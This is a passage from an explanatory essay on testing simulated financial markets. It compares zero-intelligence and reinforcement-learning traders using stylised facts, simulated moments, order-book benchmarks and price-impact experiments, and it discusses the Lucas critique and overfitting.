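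In Farmer and colleagues' simpler model, the variance of price changes is proportional to μ^(5/2)/α² if nothing else changes, where μ is the rate of market orders and α is the rate of limit orders. Doubling α and raising μ by 74% would leave the variance the same, so in this model you can't infer either rate from volatility alone.

The calibration method may also be partly responsible. It estimated six parameters from only five statistics, and gave nearly all the weight to the mean and standard deviation. The five statistics described price levels, not returns, so the kurtosis was not the one in Cont's list. However, Platt and Gebbie also varied the parameters two at a time. The fit had a clear optimum for the two depth parameters but was nearly flat over wide ranges of α and μ, and of δ and Δ. So having too few statistics isn't the only reason the depth parameters differed from the others.

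The calibration's one real success was reproducing the usual persistence in buying and selling, which the Johannesburg data showed. The model did not show this persistence with its original parameters but did with the calibrated ones, although the search used no information about the direction of trades.

Platt and Gebbie conclude that prices can reveal how traders place orders in the book, but that the link between prices and traders' behaviour is ambiguous. The distinction is debatable, since choosing how far from the market to place an order is also behaviour. They suspect that realistic order matching makes the link ambiguous, because only order prices and the flow of buying and selling clearly affect the simulated price. A model might therefore be useful without the details of behaviour, even if real traders behave in complex ways. In the journal version, *Can agent-based models probe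 market microstructure?* (Platt and Gebbie, 2018), they are more cautious and allow that better calibration methods might solve the problem, or that the opportunities traders exploit might matter more than how they exploit them.

The ambiguity matters most when a policy conclusion depends on a parameter that can't be determined from prices. In earlier work, Platt and Gebbie calibrated a model that its designers had used to study flash crashes by varying the number of high-frequency traders. The model reproduced well-known stylised facts, but the calibration could not determine how many high-frequency traders there should be, and changing their number had erratic effects on the simulated prices.

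RL markets could have the same problem with rewards. Training sets the thousands of parameters in a policy network, but the designer chooses the reward, and traders trained on different rewards might reproduce the same prices equally well.

### Failures are more informative than passes

The stylised-facts test can still show that a model is wrong. Pruna and colleagues began with a model by Franke and Westerhoff that already matched returns well but kept the fundamental value constant. The price keeps returning to that value, a pattern that real traders could exploit. A standard statistical test detected this pattern in 27% of 10,000 simulations, compared with an expected false-alarm rate of 10% for true random walks. When Pruna and colleagues let the fundamental value follow a random walk, the figure fell to 7.5%. However, a single simulation would probably have missed the fault, and they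 fixed it by changing how the fundamental value behaves, not by making the traders more realistic.

Matching several facts at once is also harder than matching each separately, even when the facts overlap. Malmsten and Teräsvirta's formulas imply that in a GARCH model with normal noise, the autocorrelation of squared returns at the first lag must be greater than

K / [3(K + 2)]

where K is again the excess kurtosis. Shares in the Swedish bank SEB had an excess kurtosis of 15, which requires an autocorrelation above 0.294. The actual figure was 0.267. The model can match either number but not both. Among the 27 most traded shares in Stockholm, only four had a combination within the model's reach.

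Noise with heavier tails makes such combinations possible in principle. But when Malmsten and Teräsvirta fitted that version to SEB, it implied a total kurtosis of 56, compared with 18 in the data. A single crash can raise kurtosis and lower the autocorrelation of squared returns, so the exact figures for one share deserve some caution. The joint test is still much more demanding than checking whether two numbers are positive. GARCH also fails on asymmetry. With symmetric noise, its one-period returns have no skewness, even in versions where falls raise volatility more than rises do.

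### Useful without being true in detail

Some uses of a model don't require it to have the right mechanism. A bank can forecast tomorrow's volatility with GARCH, and Farmer and colleagues used a model of random orders to predict how spreads differ between London shares. Safari and colleagues value the stylised facts as reference points whether or not anyone understands their cause, for example to check artificial data made to supplement real records. Such data mainly needs to match the real statistics, but more closely than the rough resemblance that Brandouy and colleagues criticised in ZI markets.

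A fund that wants to test a large sale needs more than a match with the stylised facts, because its own orders will change the market. An exchange that wants to test a new rule needs the most, because traders may change their behaviour in response. The case for the extra complexity of learning traders is strongest here, even if random traders match the stylised facts equally well.

### Traders change when the rules do

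The argument comes from macroeconomics. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that a model's success at forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy. Economists of the time fitted equations to past data and assumed that the equations would hold under any policy. But the equations summarised people's decisions, which depended on what people expected under the old policy.

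Household spending is one of his examples. People who think a rise in income is temporary save most of it, and people who expect it to last spend more. Suppose most past rises were temporary and households spent 30% of them. A government that used 30% to predict the effect of a permanent tax cut would predict too little spending, however well that figure fitted past data. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

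It applies to simulated markets. Suppose an exchange raises the tick size from one cent to five, and the spread is always one tick. A trader who buys at the bid and sells at the ask used to earn one cent per share and now earns five, so more traders will want to post limit orders. ZI traders with an order rate fitted under the old rule will keep sending orders at that rate. Reinforcement learners can discover that posting limit orders has become more profitable if they are retrained under the new rule.

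Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *ADAGE* that most simulations with learned behaviour use policies that stay fixed after training, so the Lucas critique applies to them as well. To address this, they include the rules in what each agent observes and vary those rules during training, so that one policy covers many possible rules. An outer program changes the rules to optimise its own objective while the agents learn to respond.

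In one demonstration, the outer program set taxes on income and assets in a simulated economy. Households responded by working less, saving less and consuming more, and their total welfare was higher than in an economy without taxes. This shows that the method can find a policy and a response to it together. Because the comparison was with another simulation, we can't tell from it whether real households would respond that way.

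Learning also moves the problem from the traders' behaviour to their rewards. The takers in Yao and colleagues' market earn part of their reward for buying and selling at preset rates. If an exchange introduced a fee on every trade, they would still be rewarded for trading at those rates, whatever real investors did. The traders' goals have to stay the same under a new rule even though their actions change, but a goal invented to make prices look realistic may not stay the same.

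Traders can also adapt without reinforcement learning. Wright and Wellman tuned ZI traders until none could expect to gain by changing its settings. A researcher could repeat that tuning after each rule change so that the ZI traders respond to the new rule too. In Wright and Wellman's markets, a learner found behaviour only slightly more profitable than that of the tuned traders, so the two methods might give similar predictions.

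The programs themselves are another source of doubt. *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) rebuilt a model designed to assess features of market structure. The replicators could not be sure that others would have interpreted the original description the same way. They also note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has expressed doubts about whether such models can be trusted.

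Evidence that learning helps would have to come from a real rule change. Researchers would set the traders' rewards and all other parameters using data from before the change, retrain the traders under the new rule, and predict the new spread, volume and volatility before looking at the later data. They would do the same with ZI traders, once with their old settings and once retuned for the new rule. Better predictions from the RL traders across several rule changes would justify using them, even if all the simulated markets had matched the stylised facts equally well beforehand. The RL studies scored against Cont's list can't provide this evidence because they compared simulated and real prices under only one set of rules.

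## How could a market of learning traders be validated more strictly?

A real rule change would be the hardest test of a simulated market, but researchers can't arrange one when they need it. They can still make the usual comparison with real data much harder to pass by scoring how far each statistic is from its real value, looking at the order book as well as the price, and disturbing the simulated market to see how it reacts.

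### Scoring the distance from real returns

The method of simulated moments, which Platt and Gebbie used for calibration, can also serve as a test. A "moment" here is any summary statistic of the returns, such as the tail index. The researcher chooses several, computes them for the real and simulated returns, and combines the gaps into one score:

J = (m − m*)ᵀ W (m − m*)

The list m holds the simulated statistics and m* the real ones. W is a weight matrix, usually the inverse of the covariance matrix of the real statistics' sampling errors. This choice gives less weight to statistics that are hard to measure precisely and accounts for correlated errors. If the errors are independent, J is the sum of the squared gaps between the simulated and real statistics, with each gap measured in standard errors.

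Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Excess kurtosis | Autocorrelation of absolute returns | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real share | 7.8 (standard error 2) | 0.20 (standard error 0.03) | |
| Model A | 12 | 0.19 | 2.1² + 0.33² = 4.5 |
| Model B | 8 | 0.10 | 0.1² + 3.33² = 11.1 |

Both models pass a checklist for heavy tails and volatility clustering. But model B scores above 5.99, which a correct model would do only 5% of the time, so the test rejects it even though its kurtosis is almost exactly right.

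The example assumes that the two sampling errors are independent and ignores noise in the simulation. Either simplification could change the result. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, model A's score would rise to 7.0 and the test would reject it too. If the simulated series were as short and as noisy as the real one, the variances would double, the scores would halve, and model B would pass with 5.6. To reduce this noise, researchers usually simulate a much longer series than the real one. The threshold also assumes that nobody tuned the models to these two numbers. A model with two free parameters could probably match both exactly, so the numbers could not then be used to test it.

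*Structural Stochastic Volatility in Asset Pricing Dynamics* (Franke and Westerhoff, 2011) uses the method to compare seven models of fundamentalists and chartists. Both groups' orders contain random noise, but the chartists' orders contain more, so volatility rises when traders switch to chartism. The models differ in what makes traders switch and in whether a logit formula sets the size of each group directly or traders move between the groups gradually.

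The researchers fitted each model to 6,866 daily returns of the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2007. They used nine statistics: the autocorrelation of returns at lag one, the tail index, the average absolute return, and the autocorrelation of absolute returns at six lags from 1 to 100 days. To see how large J could get by chance, they cut the real returns into long blocks and drew blocks at random to make 5,000 alternative histories. They set the threshold so that 95% of these histories scored below it, then counted how many of each model's simulations also scored below it. They also measured the share of simulations in which all nine statistics fell within the 95% confidence intervals around the real values.

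| What makes traders switch | How they switch | Runs below the J threshold | Runs with all nine statistics in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past profit | Logit | 22.7% | 5.1% |
| Past profit, fixed preference | Logit | 23.5% | 12.4% |
| Past profit, herding, fixed preference | Logit | 24.1% | 13.7% |
| Herding, fixed preference, mispricing | Logit | 32.6% | 10.1% |
| Past profit | Gradual | 12.7% | 0.5% |
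| Past profit, fixed preference | Gradual | 21.3% | 6.8% |
| Herding, fixed preference, mispricing | Gradual | 24.0% | 22.1% |
| Resampled real returns | | 95% | 32.6% |

Franke and Westerhoff treat the first measure as a p-value, and all seven models pass. That is lenient, because resampled real returns score 95% on it, while about two thirds of even the winning model's simulations exceed the threshold. They reply that resampling one history probably understates how much real histories could vary. Pruna and colleagues point out that resampling in blocks also breaks long memory wherever two blocks join, so they drew single days instead, each with the earlier days needed to calculate its lagged correlations.

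The two measures also rank the models differently. The model with the best J score came only fourth on the second measure, mainly because its tail index was in range in just 23% of runs. When the researchers refitted the models to do well on the second measure, this model came first on it with 26.6%, but its result on the first measure fell to 19.5%. A researcher who chooses the measure after seeing the results can therefore choose which model comes first.

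Switching by past profit is the mechanism in the contest closest to learning from reward, and the best model on each measure did not use it. After the refitting, however, the four best models were within three percentage points of one another on the second measure, and two of them used past profit.

This method would be slow for an RL market, because the traders need retraining whenever the researcher changes their rewards. Each of Yao and colleagues' runs took 20 hours, so at that rate trying 1,000 settings one after another would take more than two years.

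### Looking inside the order book

A simulated market can have plausible prices but an unrealistic order book. *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data* (Coletta, Moulin and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier simulator that reproduced stylised facts but could place only limit orders. With no cancellations or market orders to remove them, the orders waiting at the best prices grew exponentially.

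The 2020 version of *Get Real* lists regularities that would expose such a fault. In real markets, for example, the volume waiting at the best price roughly follows a gamma distribution, the lifetimes of orders follow a power law, and trading is heaviest near the open and the close. Vyetrenko and colleagues used this list to compare five set-ups. Their noise traders each send one random market order a day, and their value traders act on a noisy estimate of the share's value. That value comes either from a random process or from the share's real price history.

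| Set-up | Traders | Source of the share's value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 noise, 100 value | Random process | Not the closest on any return statistic |
| 2 | The same, plus 1 market maker and 25 trend-followers | Random process | Closest on volatility clustering; better order flow |
| 3 | As in 1 | Real prices | Closest on heavy tails and autocorrelation of returns |
| 4 | As in 2 | Real prices | Better order flow |
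| 5 | None; replays recorded orders | Real prices | Realistic by construction, but cannot react |

The set-up with the most realistic tails had less realistic order flow, so a different set-up would have come out best if the test had used prices alone. Its realistic tails are also weak evidence about its traders, because the value traders were following real prices. The simulated markets' match to the daily pattern of trading is weak evidence too, because the researchers had drawn the noise traders' arrival times from a U-shaped distribution. None of the four interactive markets matched the link between volume and volatility, and all had too many orders arriving almost simultaneously.

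Vyetrenko and colleagues judged these matches mainly from charts. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the distance between the real and simulated distributions in two ways. One measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares in each category. If the real spread is one cent 70% of the time and two cents 30% of the time, and the simulated spread is split evenly between them, the distance is 0.2. The other measure is related to the optimal-transport distance that Hashimoto and Izumi used. The benchmark covers spreads, volumes, the time between messages and the time until cancellation. It also compares conditional distributions, such as the spread at each hour of the day.

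Nagy and colleagues tested five models on Alphabet and Intel shares. Four are neural networks that learn from market records to generate orders, and the fifth is an older model in which orders arrive at random. None of the five includes individual traders. The best network beat the random model on almost every score, but its errors grew the longer it ran, so good results over a minute may not hold over an hour.

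The benchmark also trains a classifier to tell real order books from generated ones. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The classifier scored 0.83 on Alphabet data from the best network and about 1 on data from the random model. This test is demanding because the classifier learns whichever differences are easiest to detect, including ones the researchers had not thought to measure.

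The order of events needs a separate test. In *Neural Estimation of Irreversibility in Real and Simulated Limit Order Book Paths*, Yeo, Cha and Hwang (2026) trained networks to tell whether a short stretch of order-book history was running forwards or backwards. They divided each stretch into blocks of about ten events, then gave one network the blocks in sequence and told the other only which blocks occurred.

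| | Seeing the sequence | Ignoring the sequence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Nvidia order book | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| Calibrated simulator | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.0006 |

The numbers measure how easy it is to tell whether the data are running forwards or backwards, per event. The simulator almost matched the real total, but hardly any of its asymmetry came from the order of the blocks. The size of the difference depends heavily on how many events go into a block, so real and simulated data need the same block size. This test could complement those for Cont's leverage effect and asymmetry in timescales, which also depend on the direction of time.

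All these tests would work on a market of RL traders, since they need only a record of its orders. But a good score would not be evidence that learning traders are necessary, because the best networks in *LOB-Bench* scored well without simulating any traders.

### Disturbing the market on purpose

To test responsiveness, Vyetrenko and colleagues added a trader to the replay and to their fourth set-up. The trader bought or sold for half an hour, at 1%, 10% or 50% of the volume traded. In the fourth set-up, larger orders moved the price further, and some of the impact remained after the trader stopped. In the replay, the price kept jumping back towards its recorded path. The researchers had slowed the value traders' arrivals for this experiment to get a more realistic response, so the result is partly due to tuning.

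Coletta and colleagues ran a similar test on a "world agent", a single neural network that learns from market records to stand in for all the traders. They added a trader that spent half an hour buying at 10%, 20% or 50% of the usual volume. They measured impact as the difference in mid-price between simulations with and without that trader, averaged over 25 runs. The price rose by about 0.5% at 10% of volume and by more than 1% at 50%. It then drifted back after the two smaller orders but not after the largest.

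Coletta and colleagues consider this consistent with real markets, but they judged the recovery from charts and did not compare its size with a real one. Yao and colleagues' experiment with sudden sales had the same limitation. A stricter test needs a target number, and for large orders that traders split into many small ones, the square-root rule for price impact provides one:

I = σY(Q/V)^β, with β about 0.5

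Here I is the expected price change, σ the daily volatility, Q the size of the whole order, V the daily volume and Y a constant of about 0.5. After the order is complete, the impact typically falls to about two thirds of its peak within one or two times the order's duration, and to about half after ten times that duration.

In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five neural order generators on five Nasdaq shares against these figures. They inserted 100 small market orders, making up 10% of all market orders at the time, once as buy orders and once as sell orders. They then took half the difference between the two results, which cancels any drift the simulator would have had without the inserted orders.

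In all 25 combinations of model and share, the price responded to the orders, although the developers had trained the models only to predict the next piece of market data. The exponent β ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, so an order four times as large moved the price 2.4 to 5.4 times as far, not twice as far. The researchers found no price recovery afterwards in any of the models, and tentatively attribute this to the models' short memory of past messages. A fund that tested a large sale in such a simulator would therefore probably misjudge the cost.

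Even a correct exponent would not show that simulated traders had reacted. Some impact is mechanical, because a large order uses up the best prices. On AMD shares, replays with a simple rule for price impact had exponents of 0.73 to 0.81, within the range of the neural models. Nigmatulin and colleagues therefore ran each test a second time, in which the inserted orders still traded but were hidden from the model as it generated messages. The difference between the two runs is the model's reaction.

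The same control would work for RL traders if the researcher hid the test orders from them. Yao and colleagues' untrained market is a useful comparison, but it can't separate a trader's reaction from the mechanics of the exchange in this way.

Another option is to build the right response into the simulator. In Noble and colleagues' simulator, the slowing impact and partial recovery come from a running total of recent buying and selling, which gives older trades less weight and influences new orders. This is useful for testing a trading strategy, but it does not show whether learning traders would produce the same response on their own.

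### Rules for a fairer comparison

Better statistics won't help if the comparison favours one side. The weaknesses of existing studies suggest some rules for designing the next one.

The stylised facts tested should depend on the asset and the timescale. For example, a simulated daily index should show a leverage effect, but one share's minute-by-minute prices need not. Researchers therefore have to run every test on comparable real data first, and scores become harder to compare across studies.

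Each test also needs a reference for noise. White noise understates the noise in real data, but two additions that each take seconds would help. Shuffling the real returns keeps their heavy tails but destroys their order, which gives a better reference for volatility clustering. Randomly flipping the signs of the returns keeps the clustering but removes any leverage effect.

The zero-intelligence baseline should be calibrated as thoroughly as the RL market. Both should get the same number of attempts on the same exchange, and the random traders should include a version already known to produce heavy tails. This would take little computing time, since a random-order model needed about four seconds to generate some 40,000 messages in Nigmatulin and colleagues' tests. It would take more of the researcher's time, because they would have to improve a model that competes with their own.

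Comparing the RL traders with untrained and frozen copies shows how much of the result comes from training. The untrained copies add only simulation time. The frozen copies should have as much total training as the traders that keep learning, which could double the training time. Testing the exchange software separately also helps. *TradeFM* (2026) did this before using a simulated exchange to evaluate its trade-generating model.

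Researchers should set aside some dates before calibration begins. Yeo and colleagues used nine trading days for training, three for calibration and the last three for testing, and kept overlapping stretches of data in the same group. *FlowLOB* (2026) describes harder tests, on a share not used to fit the model and at intervals of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds. Holding data back leaves less for fitting, which matters most for rare events such as crashes.

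Some facts should also be kept out of the fitting so that they can test the model independently. For example, the J winner in Franke and Westerhoff's contest often failed a random-walk test that nobody had used to fit it. Such a test stops being independent evidence once the model is changed to pass it, as Pruna and colleagues later did.

Finally, a study needs many random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's chance events. Pruna and colleagues found that results varied considerably even between simulations of 68,660 days, so they repeated their calibration with 1,000 seeds and kept the one with the median score. For RL traders, the seed also affects what they learn, so simulating one trained market for longer can't replace a new training run. A hundred runs at Yao and colleagues' pace would take about twelve weeks on one machine.

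Running more simulations can't make up for too few days of real data. Nigmatulin and colleagues used 1,024 simulations in each direction, spread over 20 trading days. When they used fewer than five days, the confidence interval was often narrower, but it contained the full-sample result only 40% to 68% of the time.

### Can a test be too strict?

The main objection to strict matching is that it can lead to overfitting. Real data record only one history, so every statistic is partly due to chance. In the example with models A and B, even a correct model would have an average score of 2, so a modeller who adjusts a model to lower its score from 2 to 0 is fitting noise. The resampled S&P 500 returns had all nine statistics in range only about a third of the time, and a model that had them all in range every time would raise the suspicion that it had been fitted too closely to one particular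 history.

Free parameters make this worse. The model with the best J score in Franke and Westerhoff's contest has seven parameters fitted to nine statistics, which leaves little to test. An RL market also involves choices that are easy to overlook, such as the reward weights and the mix of traders. If a researcher adjusts these after looking at the simulated prices, they are calibrated parameters too, and the study should report how many versions the researcher tried.

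Researchers can also end up optimising a model for the benchmark itself. *Painting the market* (2025) reports that its model achieved the best results on *LOB-Bench* at the time, but the model still had trouble generalising and struggled with shares whose tick size is large relative to their price. Testing on held-out dates, shares and facts is the best protection, because a model that has memorised one history should do worse on them.

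With enough data, a strict test will reject every model, since all models simplify. Franke and Westerhoff accept that any such model is false if taken literally. It is therefore more useful to compare an RL market with a well-tuned ZI one than to ask whether either is indistinguishable from reality. Which errors matter depends on the model's purpose. A fund planning a large sale can ignore an error in the timing of orders within a millisecond, but not a simulated price that never recovers after the sale.
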